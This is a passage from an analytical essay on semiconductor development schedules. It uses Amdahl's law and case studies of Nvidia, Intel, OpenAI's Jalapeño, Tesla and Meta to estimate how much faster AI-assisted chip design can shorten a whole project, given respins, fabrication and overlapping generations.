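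Three months is the best estimate of the delay, although Nvidia never gave a number. Fortune (2024) noted that fourth-quarter shipments were still within the company's earlier plan for the second half of the year, though at the late end. A first shipment and a production ramp are different milestones, so the roughly six months between the promised second-quarter shipments and the fourth-quarter ramp is not a measure of the delay.

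A three-month delay is shorter than the middle estimate for any of the corrections above. Nvidia didn't say which layers it changed. It may have needed only a few new wiring masks, prioritized the lots, or started the correction well before the first press reports. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'* (Tom's Hardware) reported in October that Nvidia had fixed the flaw months earlier and was about to begin mass production of the new version.

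The cost of the masks hardly mattered. Kress expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the fourth quarter. If that meant $3 billion, it was about $33 million a day, so even a complete $40 million mask set would have cost little more than a day's revenue.

### Intel's Sapphire Rapids

The first version of Sapphire Rapids, Ice Lake's successor, powered on in June 2020, according to SemiAnalysis. By mid-2022 Intel had made 12 steppings (A0, A1, B0, C0, C1, C2, D0, E0, E2, E3, E4 and E5), according to Igor's Lab (2022), a German hardware site that cited confidential Intel documents. The article's writer could not remember any other project that had needed so many.

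Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Sapphire Rapids Had 500 Bugs, Launch Window Moves Further* counts these 12 steppings as respins, but A0 was the original chip, so there were 11. Eleven respins in two years is about one every two months, which is less than the estimated time for even a small wiring change. By the usual naming, B0, C0, D0 and E0 were major revisions, and at six months each they would have taken the full two years on their own. Intel must have pushed these wafers through its fabs quickly, started new steppings before it had finished testing the old ones, or both.

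The documents also listed almost 500 problems. Intel can't have needed new silicon for most of them, since fixing them all that way would have meant correcting about 45 in each of the 11 respins. Many were probably duplicates, problems with the test systems, or faults that microcode could handle.

Intel's public dates slipped several times:

| Date of statement | Production starts | Volume or general availability |
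|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Fourth quarter of 2021 | First half of 2022 |
| June 2021 | First quarter of 2022 | Second quarter of 2022 |
| June 2022 | Already under way for selected customers | Later in 2022 than planned |
| July 2022 | – | Ramp in late 2022, wide availability in 2023 |

Tom's Hardware reported the original plan. In April 2021 chief executive Pat Gelsinger still expected production around the end of that year, according to The Stack. Eight weeks later Spelman, then head of Intel's server processor group, announced the first delay, writing that the company was adding validation time because the chip had so many new features. *Intel's Sapphire Rapids Delayed Yet Again*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel gave the same explanation for the June 2022 delay.

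In July 2022 Intel gave a more specific reason. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Talks Sapphire Rapids Respin, Granite Rapids Power-On, AWS Deal* reports that the chip had a security fault that had to be fixed in hardware, so Intel had to make and test another stepping. Some customers were already using earlier versions, perhaps with the affected features switched off. These were probably large cloud companies that could do without those features. The general market had to wait for the new stepping.

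Intel launched Sapphire Rapids in January 2023, 31 months after the first power-on. That was about a year after the planned start of production and 7 to 12 months after planned general availability. The security respin probably accounts for about half a year of the delay, since Intel had expected high-volume production around mid-2022 before it moved the ramp to the end of the year. Intel announced no separate delay for most of the other steppings. Some must have fitted into the 16 to 18 months Intel had originally allowed between power-on and production.

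Despite the many steppings, Intel paused some shipments after the launch because of another bug. Tom's Hardware said the bug had not appeared with commercially available software. Intel promised changes to its design and validation methods that would take full effect with the next generation.

### Taping out early on purpose

A low rate of first-silicon success does not necessarily mean poor engineering. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, according to Schirrmeister. Semiconductor Engineering adds that large companies designing advanced chips for their own use include a respin in the budget. Other respins bring improvements as well as corrections, as Jalapeño's B0 stepping does.

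A team may tape out early because real chips expose rare faults much sooner than an emulator can. The team can also keep simulating while the first chips are in the fab, and use the next stepping to fix any faults it finds.

The model above gives a rough estimate of when longer verification saves time. Suppose it halved the number of serious faults at tape-out, from 3 to 1.5. First-silicon success would rise from 5 to 22 per cent, and if each respin removed 75 per cent of the remaining faults, the average number of respins would fall from 1.7 to 1.2. Avoiding half a respin would save one and a half to three months on average, so the team would finish sooner if the extra verification took one month, but later if it took four.

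The answer depends on how much money the company has. Half of a $40 million mask set costs $20 million. Nvidia would gladly pay that to launch a month earlier, but a start-up might not have it. Engineers also learn less from a very faulty first chip. If its memory or boot sequence doesn't work, they can't run the software that would expose the rarer faults, and the first respin only makes that testing possible.

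There is little evidence on how many respins are planned, because the published survey results don't separate planned respins from unplanned ones. The last security respin of Sapphire Rapids and the Blackwell correction were clearly unplanned. In 2024, 75 per cent of projects were behind schedule, compared with about two thirds historically, so the teams evidently hadn't allowed enough time for everything that went wrong. This doesn't prove that respins caused the delays, since about two thirds of projects were late even when first-silicon success was near 30 per cent.

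Some early tape-outs also come from a shortage of engineers. Graham told Semiconductor Engineering that companies that used to make one chip every 18 months now make four or five a year, and that nobody is hiring enough people for four times as many tape-outs. Chris Mueth of the test-equipment maker Keysight said teams under pressure have to guess which simulations they can skip. Better verification tools would help these teams more than they would help a company that chose to tape out early after weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of a respin.

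Planning for a respin keeps the project on schedule, but the schedule still has to include the respin's months in the fab. Two planned respins add six to twelve months. A company that avoided both through longer verification would save less time than that, because its first tape-out would come later.

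## How the delays limit the gain from faster design

Halving a chip's design time cuts the total wait by less than half, because fabrication and lab testing take as long as before. Jalapeño went from first RTL to tape-out in nine months, where a conventional project would have needed about 21. That made the whole project, up to the planned first deployment, about 1.5 times as fast. If design had taken no time at all, the project would have been 2.6 times as fast. A respin lowers both figures, unless better design avoids it.

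### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, argued that extra processors can speed up a computer only so far, because some part of every program has to run one step after another. The formula that carries his name applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest does not:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The baker who needs 180 minutes to make a loaf spends 20 of them kneading, so f is 0.11. If a machine kneads the dough in one minute, s is 20 and the overall speed-up is 1.12.

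As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). For the baker this limit is 1.125, so a machine that kneads in one second would be hardly better than one that takes a minute.

### The law for a chip project

For a chip, it helps to write out the total time stage by stage:

T = D + F + V + R × (C + F + V)

- T is the total time from the first RTL until the chip is ready for use.
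- D is design, from the first RTL to tape-out.
- F is fabrication, which here includes masks, wafers, packaging and the factory's tests.
- V is validation, from the arrival of the chips until the company approves them or knows what to correct.
- R is the number of respins.
- C is the repair, in which engineers design the correction and repeat the sign-off checks.

Faster design tools shorten D and usually C. If both fell to zero, T would be (1 + R) × (F + V), which is the number of passes through the fab and the lab multiplied by the length of each pass. The maximum speed-up is the original T divided by this remaining time.

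A respin usually takes less time than the first pass, since it may change only the wiring and the engineers already know how to start the chip. The calculations below therefore treat everything in the brackets as one block of three to six months. A respin counts only if the launch has to wait for it.

### Settling Jalapeño's dates

Jalapeño almost certainly taped out in November 2025. Shan and colleagues give that month for the complete design, including its package. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from the conference where OpenAI presented the chip, describes a timeline slide with the architecture concept in late 2024, the RTL freeze in 2025 and the tape-out in late 2025. The only conflicting evidence is Ho's apparent slip about when the work started, in his interview with Tom's Hardware.

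According to the same interview, the first chips came online in May 2026, and Shan and colleagues counted three months of bring-up by late August. ServeTheHome's account of the slide says that Codex, OpenAI's programming system, was running in early 2026, which is too early for chips that arrived in May. Codex may have run on an emulator, or the reporter, who was typing during the talk, may have got the date slightly wrong. If the chips did arrive earlier, a month or two would move from fabrication to validation, and the total would stay the same.

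The start date is less certain. ServeTheHome confirms that OpenAI counts the nine months from the initial RTL, which puts the start around February 2025. But at about that time, TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI was in the final stages of producing its first chip and expected to send it to TSMC within months. A chip at that stage would already have its initial RTL, which suggests that the work started earlier.

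Reuters' sources may have been too optimistic. OpenAI may also have changed its plans. TechSpot described the early-2025 design as able to train and run models, while OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño from scratch to run them. If engineers reused ideas or code from an earlier attempt, the chip took more work than the nine-month figure suggests. Shan and colleagues' figure of 16 months, counted from the first hiring, avoids this problem but includes time spent building a team.

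### Whether deployment has begun

In October 2025, a month before the tape-out, OpenAI (2025) announced that Broadcom would start deploying racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. By June 2026, the target for the first deployment was the end of that year, still within the original window. OpenAI repeated that target in August.

By the beginning of December, there was still no clear report that deployment had started. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* says that OpenAI is deploying the chip internally, but it is about the choice of host processor and gives no date, so it may refer to test systems. *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT on 3 November, still described the first deployments as planned for the end of the year.

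On 1 December, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* carried a Reuters summary of a report that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a leased data centre. Reuters could not verify the report, and the data centre's owner was still negotiating the loans to build it out. Shan and colleagues estimate that a pair of racks with 128 chips uses roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power about 240,000 chips. OpenAI can't have that many before production rises in 2027.

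The first deployment, at the end of 2026, is therefore still a plan. If it slipped by three months, it would come 16 months after tape-out instead of 13.

### What the nine months saved

Ho put the old baseline at 18 months to two years, with a midpoint of 21 months. Adding the 13 months from tape-out to the planned first deployment gives 34 months for a conventional project and 22 for Jalapeño. In Amdahl's formula, f, the share of the conventional schedule spent on design, is 21/34, or 0.62, and s, the speed-up in design, is 21/9, or 2.3. The overall speed-up is 34/22, or 1.5. Even if design took no time, the speed-up would be only 34/13, or 2.6.

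Across Ho's range, the speed-up is 1.4 to 1.7 and the ceiling is 2.4 to 2.8. If deployment slipped by three months, the speed-up would stay at about 1.5 and the ceiling would fall to 2.3.

The next table shows what still faster design would achieve if the 13 months stayed the same.

| Design time | Design speed-up | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 months | 1 | 34 months | 1 |
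| 9 months | 2.3 | 22 months | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 7 | 16 months | 2.1 |
| 1 month | 21 | 14 months | 2.4 |
| 1 day | about 640 | 13 months | 2.6 |

Cutting design from nine months to one would still save eight months, which is a lot in a market where Nvidia replaces its products every year or two, but cutting it further to one day would save less than another month. At nine months, design already takes up only 41 per cent of the total, and halving the six months of fabrication would save OpenAI as much time as cutting design to six months.

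The result also depends on the choice of milestone. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output towards the end of 2027, about 25 months after tape-out.

| Milestone | After tape-out | Conventional total | Jalapeño total | Speed-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First silicon | 6 months | 27 months | 15 months | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| First deployment (plan) | 13 months | 34 months | 22 months | 1.5 | 2.6 |
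| Most of the output (plan) | 25 months | 46 months | 34 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The 25 months in the last row include both steps that must happen in sequence and the time OpenAI's suppliers need to make enough chips. The suppliers could shorten the production time by adding capacity. Memory may be in the shortest supply. iXBT reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met the heads of Samsung and SK Group while OpenAI was looking for suppliers. It also cites a forecast that the average price of stacked memory could rise by 121 per cent in 2027.

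Counting from an earlier starting point also lowers the gain. If a conventional project needed the same seven months of hiring and planning before its first RTL, it would take 41 months to reach first deployment, compared with 29 for the faster project, a speed-up of 1.4. Instant design from RTL onwards would raise the speed-up to about 2.

### How much of the gain came from AI

The 2.3-fold speed-up is for the whole design effort. OpenAI credits three causes: close work between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and its own models. Shan and colleagues also mention a strong team and a lot of money. The company also avoided risks that might have slowed it down. Ho told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI chose AMD's established Turin processor as the host partly because this let the team design the system quickly.

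OpenAI has published no estimate of how long the same team would have taken without AI. If the team would have needed 15 months for design, AI made design 1.7 times as fast and the whole project 1.3 times as fast (22 months instead of 28). The baseline is only one executive's rough figure for the industry, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the people who used them.

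### What a respin changes

A six-month respin adds six months to both projects. The conventional total rises from 34 to 40 months and Jalapeño's from 22 to 28, so the speed-up falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The ceiling falls further, from 2.6 to 2.1, because the stages outside the first design now take 19 months. With a three-month respin, the speed-up stays at about 1.5 and the ceiling is 2.3.

If AI also shortened the repair, the loss would be slightly smaller. If designing the correction and repeating sign-off take one of the six months, eliminating that month would raise the ceiling only from 2.1 to 2.2.

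Jalapeño already has a second stepping, B0, but it is hard to say whether to count it as a respin. B0 was in the fab by 25 August, about three months after A0 arrived. In that time the engineers would have had to test A0, decide on the changes and repeat the checks, so they had probably prepared some of the changes before A0 arrived. If B0 takes six months to come back, as A0 did, its first chips will reach OpenAI between December 2026 and February 2027.

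A first deployment at the end of 2026 would then have to use A0, or a few B0 chips from a hot lot. OpenAI does not seem to have said which it plans. The rise in production during 2027 fits B0 much better. B0 may therefore help determine when OpenAI has chips in large numbers without delaying the first deployment.

A 25 per cent gain in performance per watt is unusually large for a stepping. Tom's Hardware considers it closer to the gain from a new generation, and suspects that the new team overlooked something in A0. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the chips in the lab ran at 1.70 GHz and that OpenAI planned to reach 1.80 GHz. If B0 reaches that speed, it will run about 6 per cent faster, so most of the 25 per cent must come from lower power consumption.

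B0 also improves tracing, the recording of what happens inside the running chip, which was limited on A0. Shan and colleagues think experience with the real A0 chips probably guided this change. A longer first design phase would have delayed those chips and given the team less of that experience.

### Tesla's AI5

Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving cars, has a similar wait after tape-out. According to Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (2026), it taped out in April 2026, and Tesla expects volume production in mid-2027, about 14 months later. Electrek gives 12 to 18 months as typical for this kind of car chip. Tesla also wants several hundred thousand finished boards before it switches its production lines, so some of the 14 months goes to building up stock.

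Tesla's AI5 took much longer to design than Jalapeño. In June 2024 chief executive Elon Musk promised AI5 in vehicles in the second half of 2025. Allowing 14 months from tape-out to volume production, the chip needed to tape out between about May and October 2024. It taped out in April 2026, about 18 to 23 months later. Musk had called the design finished in July 2025, nine months before tape-out. Jalapeño went from first RTL to tape-out in the same amount of time.

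If Tesla was already designing AI5 when Musk made the promise, the design took at least 22 months and the whole project at least 36. Instant design would then have made the project at least 2.6 times as fast. Musk has suggested a nine-month design cycle for later chips. With the same 14 months after design, such a chip would take 23 months, 1.6 times as fast as AI5. Electrek considers nine months unheard of for a major redesign, although it wrote this before OpenAI announced its own figure.

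AI5's long delay is therefore a good argument for faster design, because nearly all of it came before tape-out. But a faster design team could not have prevented the delay to the next chip, AI6. Electrek reports that yield trouble with Samsung's 2nm process has set AI6 back by about six months, to the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

### Better or hastier design changes the number of respins

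Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part leaves the others unchanged. This is often nearly true in a computer program, but in chip development the quality of the design affects how many times the chip has to go through the fab. The table combines the 34-month and 22-month projects with different numbers of six-month respins.

| Respins, conventional design | Respins, fast design | Conventional total | Fast total | Speed-up |
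|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 months | 22 months | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months | 28 months | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 months | 22 months | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 34 months | 28 months | 1.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 34 months | 34 months | 1.0 |

If AI both shortened the design and avoided the respin, the project would be 1.8 times as fast. If design were instant and the respin were still avoided, the speed-up would be 40/13, or 3.1, compared with a maximum of 2.1 for a project that keeps its respin. But two extra respins would add back all the time saved by shortening the design.

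We can estimate how likely that is with the earlier model, in which a design has an average of three serious faults at tape-out and each respin removes 75 per cent of those that remain. The average project then needs 1.7 respins. If haste doubled the average number of faults to six, it would need 2.2. The extra half a respin would add one and a half to three months, compared with the 12 months saved in design.

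In this model, a hasty design would need about four times as many faults to require one extra respin, and about 16 times as many to require two, which would lose the whole year if each respin takes six months. However, the model understates the harm from bad designs. A chip with 48 serious faults might not start at all, and the engineers would then find far fewer than 75 per cent of the faults in the first chips. A small company might also run out of money for masks before it had fixed all the faults.

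The same arithmetic limits how much time better verification can save. To avoid one respin on average, AI would have to remove about three quarters of the serious faults that engineers now miss, and some of those are electrical faults that no simulation shows.

Jalapeño offers some evidence on both sides. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI's engineers made major changes to the RTL up to the day they froze it, which left little time to test those changes with the rest of the design. But OpenAI says AI shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, so the team may have tested each late change more than an ordinary project would. OpenAI also reports that the circuits its models had improved worked in the real chips. A0 was good enough to run large models within three months, so anything the team overlooked did not stop the chip from working.

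Results from one chip aren't enough to tell whether AI-assisted designs need fewer respins. The industry as a whole has shown no improvement so far. More than four fifths of participants in the 2026 Siemens survey used AI in verification, but first-silicon success still fell to 5 per cent. Designs also became harder, so AI may have prevented a larger fall, but the survey can't show whether it did.

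### Faster work after tape-out

AI can also speed up some of the work in the 13 months after tape-out. A new accelerator needs kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chip. OpenAI tunes them by hand or with AI for each family of models, and some are about 3,000 lines long.

Codex and OpenAI's Astra model helped the team get three open-weight models (models anyone can download) running at high performance within two months, although none of the three was in the original production plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the one OpenAI made, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing kernels by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks, and the team went from running a model on 8 chips to running it on 32 in eight days. OpenAI supplied the performance figures. The analysts watched some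 of the tests in the lab, but they considered the workload fairly easy.

Suppose three of the months after first silicon went to software work that delayed deployment, and that this work would have taken six months without AI. The conventional project would then have taken 37 months instead of 34, and the speed-up would be 37/22, or 1.7. If design and this software work both took no time, ten months would remain, and the maximum speed-up would be 37/10, or 3.7.

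The gain disappears if the software is ready before the hardware. OpenAI can write much of the software in advance, because its simulator predicts the chip's performance to within 5 per cent. By August, Shan and colleagues regarded the software as proven and expected the remaining obstacles to be mostly hardware, such as how many chips OpenAI could get and how reliably it could run them. The company planned to collect reliability data with its data-centre partners through January 2027, and faster programming can't shorten that work because it tests whether the machines keep running for months.

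A more experienced company may need less time after tape-out even without better tools. Nvidia finished taping out Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in October 2025, and the first systems were starting to ship to customers in late August 2026. That took about ten months, while OpenAI planned 13 for a chip with the same kind of memory, made on the same process. Nvidia already had suppliers, customers and years of software to build on. Matching Nvidia's time would save OpenAI about three months, as much as cutting design from nine months to six.

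### Using the time for a better chip

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected to Amdahl's argument on the grounds that people with a faster computer usually run a larger program in the same time, rather than the same program in less time. Chip designers can likewise spend the time AI saves on trying more versions of a circuit, in which case the chip is better but the tape-out comes no earlier.

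OpenAI did some of both. It estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the area of Jalapeño's logic by about 13 per cent in the vector unit and 10 per cent in the matrix unit, which made room for more computing power without delaying the chip. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had put the saving in the vector unit at 8 per cent at the conference in August. The formula for T leaves out this benefit because it measures only time. A company that needs more computing power may prefer a chip that does 10 per cent more work to one that arrives a month sooner, especially if, like OpenAI, it can't get enough electricity for its data centres.

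## Overlapping projects: more chips per year, but late lessons

A company can start its next chip before it finishes the current one. Nvidia plans a new AI processor every year and Meta aims for one every six months, although each chip takes much longer than that to develop. The ceiling of 2.6 from the Jalapeño figures therefore limits how soon one chip can arrive, but not how many chips a company can release in a year. But with overlapping projects, engineers have to start each new chip before they know how well the last one works. If a chip takes 24 months and a new one starts every 12, the lessons from a finished chip first reach the generation after next.

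### Two chips in development at once

If a company starts a 24-month project every January, then from the third year on it finishes a chip every year and always has two in development (by Little's law, 24 months per chip divided by 12 months between starts). Two teams can alternate, each spending two years on a chip and starting a year apart. The company pays for twice as many engineers and mask sets as it would for one chip every two years.

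The designers can also move on at tape-out and leave most of the testing to others. At Ho's old baseline of 21 months for design, a company needs two design teams to tape out every year. At nine months, one team could do it with three months to spare. A team that designs 2.3 times as fast can therefore tape out 2.3 times as many chips, although each chip arrives only about 1.5 times as fast. The actual gain in output is smaller because some designers have to stay with the old chip to find faults and prepare corrections.

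### Nvidia's yearly releases

Nvidia first showed a yearly schedule for its AI systems in October 2023, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. Nvidia currently plans Rubin for the second half of 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

Nvidia brings out a new architecture about every two years and an enlarged version in between. The enlarged version is easier to design and carries less risk. The Next Platform, for example, describes Rubin Ultra as Rubin with four processor chips in each package instead of two. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, exaggerated when he described the plan in March 2026 as "Every single year, brand new architecture" (keynote transcript, Nvidia 2026).

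Huang also said in March that Rubin Ultra was taping out. Rubin's first quarter of production shipments ran from late July to late October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Rubin Ultra's designers had some experience with Rubin, because Microsoft already had a sample rack running in March, but they had to release their layout months before customers used Rubin in large numbers.

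Some lessons do come early enough to use in the next architecture. Huang recalled that early samples of Blackwell had been difficult because its rack, which linked 72 processors, was also new. Rubin kept that rack design, and Nvidia says its largest customers put Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as with Blackwell.

In June 2026 Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Nvidia had dropped the four-chip version of Rubin Ultra. SemiAnalysis gave no reason, but Hardwareluxx suspected that the large package warps during assembly, so that some chips don't make full contact with the layer below.

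In July SemiAnalysis also reported that Kyber, a new rack for 144 of the processors, had been delayed by more than a year to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, adds that the problem was in a large circuit board inside the rack, and that Nvidia scrapped a stopgap design after customers objected.

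Nvidia has not confirmed either problem. It said in July that its roadmap was intact, but Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that it did not address the Kyber report. In November it again said the roadmap was on track.

Overlapping projects can spread the effects of these faults, though they didn't cause them. Feynman is also meant to use the Kyber rack. If Kyber arrives in 2028, Nvidia will first see it in customers' data centres the same year Feynman is due, which will be too late to change Feynman's design much.

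### How many generations a lesson takes

For a lesson that engineers need at the very start of a project, the rule is:

lag in generations = time to develop a chip / time between starts, rounded up

The lag is rounded up to a whole number of generations because a lesson learned just after one project starts can't be applied until the next. With 12 months between starts, the lag is two generations if each chip takes 24 months and three if it takes 25, although in the second case a sensible company would probably delay the start by a month.

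The table applies the rule to the earlier estimates of 34 months for a conventional accelerator, 22 for Jalapeño and 13 if design took no time.

| Time per chip | Time between starts | Lag | Wait for a project that can use the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 months | 12 months | 3 generations | 36 months |
| 22 months | 12 months | 2 generations | 24 months |
| 13 months | 12 months | 2 generations | 24 months |
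| 13 months | 3 months | 5 generations | 15 months |

Jalapeño's speed reduces the lag from three generations to two, but on a yearly schedule even instant design would not reduce it further. Starting a chip every three months would cut the wait to 15 months, because a new project would begin soon after the lessons became available. In the meantime, the company would have started four more chips without those lessons.

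Many lessons are still useful after a project has started. A logic fault only has to come to light before the next chip's RTL freeze. For these lessons the rule becomes:

lag in generations = (month of the lesson − last month a project can use it) / time between starts, rounded up

Both months count from the start of their own project. The next table assumes that a new 24-month project starts every 12 months, with an RTL freeze in month 8, tape-out in month 11 and first silicon in month 17.

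| Lesson | Month it arrives | Last month a project can use it | First chip to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation exposes a logic fault | 7 | 8 | The same chip |
| Bring-up exposes a logic fault | 18 | 8 | The next chip |
| A block draws too much power | 20 | 10 | The next chip |
| Customers' models need a different balance of memory and arithmetic | 24 | 0 | The generation after next |
| A new type of link wears out after six months of use, and the architects have to replace it | 30 | 0 | Three generations later |

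A respin can apply some of these lessons to the same chip, as Jalapeño's B0 stepping does, and software changes can address others. Lessons about the architecture take the longest to apply because they arrive last and engineers need them at the start of a project.

Overlap also doesn't lengthen the chain of chips that each build on the full results of the one before. In six years, a company with 24-month projects can start three chips one after another or six that overlap. Either way, the chip it starts in the third year is the first to use everything learned from the first year's chip, and the fifth year's chip is the next, so the longest chain is three chips. With six chips, the company can compare more ideas and sell more products, but it can't respond to its own mistakes in architecture any more often.

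### Meta's six-month plan

Meta has the most ambitious schedule. Meta (2026) says it can release an AI chip every six months or less, compared with the industry's typical interval of one to two years. It developed its MTIA accelerators with Broadcom, mainly to run recommendation systems and trained AI models.

Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (March 2026) reported that the MTIA 300 was in production and the MTIA 400 had passed its lab tests. The MTIA 450 would follow in early 2027 and the MTIA 500 later that year. By September, Meta planned to deploy the 450 in data centres in the first half of 2027 and the 500 towards the end of the year, according to Mint's *Bid to cut Nvidia dependence?*. That leaves six to twelve months between the two chips, so Meta's claim of six months or less is probably optimistic.

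Meta had several generations of its MTIA chip at different stages in September. *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in July that one MTIA chip would enter production in September. This was probably the 400, because Meta had already tested it. The first 12 samples of the 450 arrived from TSMC on 1 September, and Asianet Newsable's *Meta To Reportedly Launch New AI Chip In 2027* reports that Meta expected to finish designing the 500 about a month later.

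The 500's designers therefore had only a few weeks of results from the 450, though those results were good. The samples ran several AI models on the first day and performed within 2 to 3 per cent of the simulations. Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”* adds that tests had found no design problems, but that months of testing and tuning remained. Anything Meta learns in those months, or from using the 450 in its data centres in 2027, would come too late for the 500's first tape-out.

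Meta says chips often reach production two years after engineers first predict what software the chips will run. At one chip every six months, that is a lag of four generations. Meta tries to reduce the lag by building each accelerator from chiplets, which are separate pieces of silicon in one package. Engineers can replace one chiplet and keep the others, which Meta says takes months instead of years. The 400, 450 and 500 accelerators also share a rack, chassis and network.

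Reuse limits the harm from a late lesson, because an unchanged part has already worked in an earlier product. Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, said each generation takes on "a little bit more risk". If engineers change little and simulate it accurately, the finished chip behaves mostly as expected. The approach works less well for large changes, such as the 500's rearrangement of its computing part into four smaller chiplets.

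### Learning more from each pass through the fab

Engineers can also get more information from each set of wafers. On a multi-project wafer, the foundry puts several customers' designs on one mask set. The customers share the cost, and each gets only its own chips. Foundries call such a run a shuttle because it leaves on a fixed date with whichever designs are ready.

The largest area a current scanner can print at once is 858 square millimetres, a limit The Next Platform also mentions. If 20 customers split that area equally, each would get about 43 square millimetres and pay $2 million towards a $40 million mask set. A wafer has room for 60 to 70 such exposures, so each customer would get 60 to 70 chips per wafer, which is plenty for testing but too few to sell.

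A shuttle saves money but doesn't speed up fabrication, because its wafers need the same layers as any others. Customers may also have to wait for the shuttle to leave. If one left every three months, the average wait would be six weeks, and a team that missed it by a day would lose almost three months. Even on an old 28nm process, masks and finished wafers would take roughly 7 to 12 weeks.

A test chip is a small chip that carries only the circuits engineers are unsure about, such as a new memory cell or a fast link. It is often made on a shuttle. Because it tapes out before the main chip, engineers can apply its lessons to the same generation. For example, if the test chip tapes out in month 3, comes back in month 7 and gives results by month 9, engineers can use those results in a main chip that tapes out in month 11.

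Faster design makes test chips harder to fit into the schedule. If AI cut the main chip's design to three months, the chip would tape out before the same test chip came back. The company would then have to start the test chip before the main design, delay the main tape-out or do without the test results. A test chip also can't show how the whole chip behaves when all its blocks run at once.

In a split lot, engineers process wafers from the same lot with different settings. They might divide 25 wafers into five groups and use a different dose of implanted atoms for each. The resulting chips range from slow to fast, so engineers can see which dose works best and whether the design tolerates normal variation in the factory.

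Suppose they need to find the dose at which a circuit stops working, and each trial shows only whether the limit is higher or lower. One trial in the middle of the range cuts it in half. Five evenly spaced trials in one lot cut it to a sixth. In general:

- With one trial per pass, r passes divide the range by 2<sup>r</sup>.
- With k trials per pass, r passes divide it by (k + 1)<sup>r</sup>.

To narrow the range at least 36-fold, engineers need six passes with one trial each or two passes with five trials each. At 96 days per pass, six passes take 576 days and two take 192. A single pass would take 35 trials instead of ten, because engineers couldn't use early results to choose later doses. Engineers can therefore reduce the waiting by running trials in parallel, but each pass they eliminate requires more extra wafers than the one before. Real measurements give more information than a yes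 or no, so engineers usually need fewer passes than this, but each pass takes just as long.

### OpenAI's next chips and the cost of changing a fleet

OpenAI is also overlapping its chip projects. In late August 2026 it was well into developing its second chip and had early plans for a third, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). In September, Tom's Hardware reported that the second chip was approaching tape-out and the third was in development.

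If the second chip tapes out between October 2026 and March 2027, it will follow Jalapeño's tape-out by 11 to 16 months. Its designers will have had at least five months to study Jalapeño's A0 chips. They will probably have little or no experience of Jalapeño in regular service, which was due to start only at the end of 2026. The third chip's architects can use that experience if they leave enough of the design open.

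Ho doubts that OpenAI will repeat Jalapeño's nine-month schedule back to back. He told Tom's Hardware that new technologies won't be ready in time, and that he doesn't want to tape out a chip that is only 2 per cent better, because "it's not worth it to change a fleet".

The arithmetic supports him if the new chips replace old ones. Suppose both cost the same and use the same power. Replacing 100 old chips with ones that are 2 per cent better adds only as much computing power as two old chips, for the price of 100. A 25 per cent improvement adds the equivalent of 25 old chips, and a doubling adds the equivalent of 100. Replacing working chips therefore makes sense only if the improvement is large or the data centre has no spare electricity for more chips.

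The argument is weaker when a company is building new data centres, because it has to buy chips anyway. On an order of $5 billion, a 2 per cent improvement is worth about $100 million. That would pay for a $40 million mask set, but perhaps not for the engineers, testing and new software as well. Old chips also stay useful for a long time when computing power is scarce. Huang said in March that cloud prices for Ampere chips, which Nvidia first shipped about six years ago, were rising. Nvidia benefits if customers believe its chips keep their value, but rising prices would be hard to explain if customers were eager to replace the old chips.

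Buyers limit the number of designs in other ways. Meta cancelled Olympus, a chip for both training and running models that was due in 2028 or 2029. Gestión reports that Song told Bloomberg cost was part of the reason, because a company buying gigawatts of chips can't accept one that costs 30 per cent more. Cloud companies also need to know years ahead what power and cooling to install, so a supplier that changed its racks every few months would make their planning harder. Shared racks, like Meta's, avoid much of this problem.

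### Could a whole chip take six to nine months?

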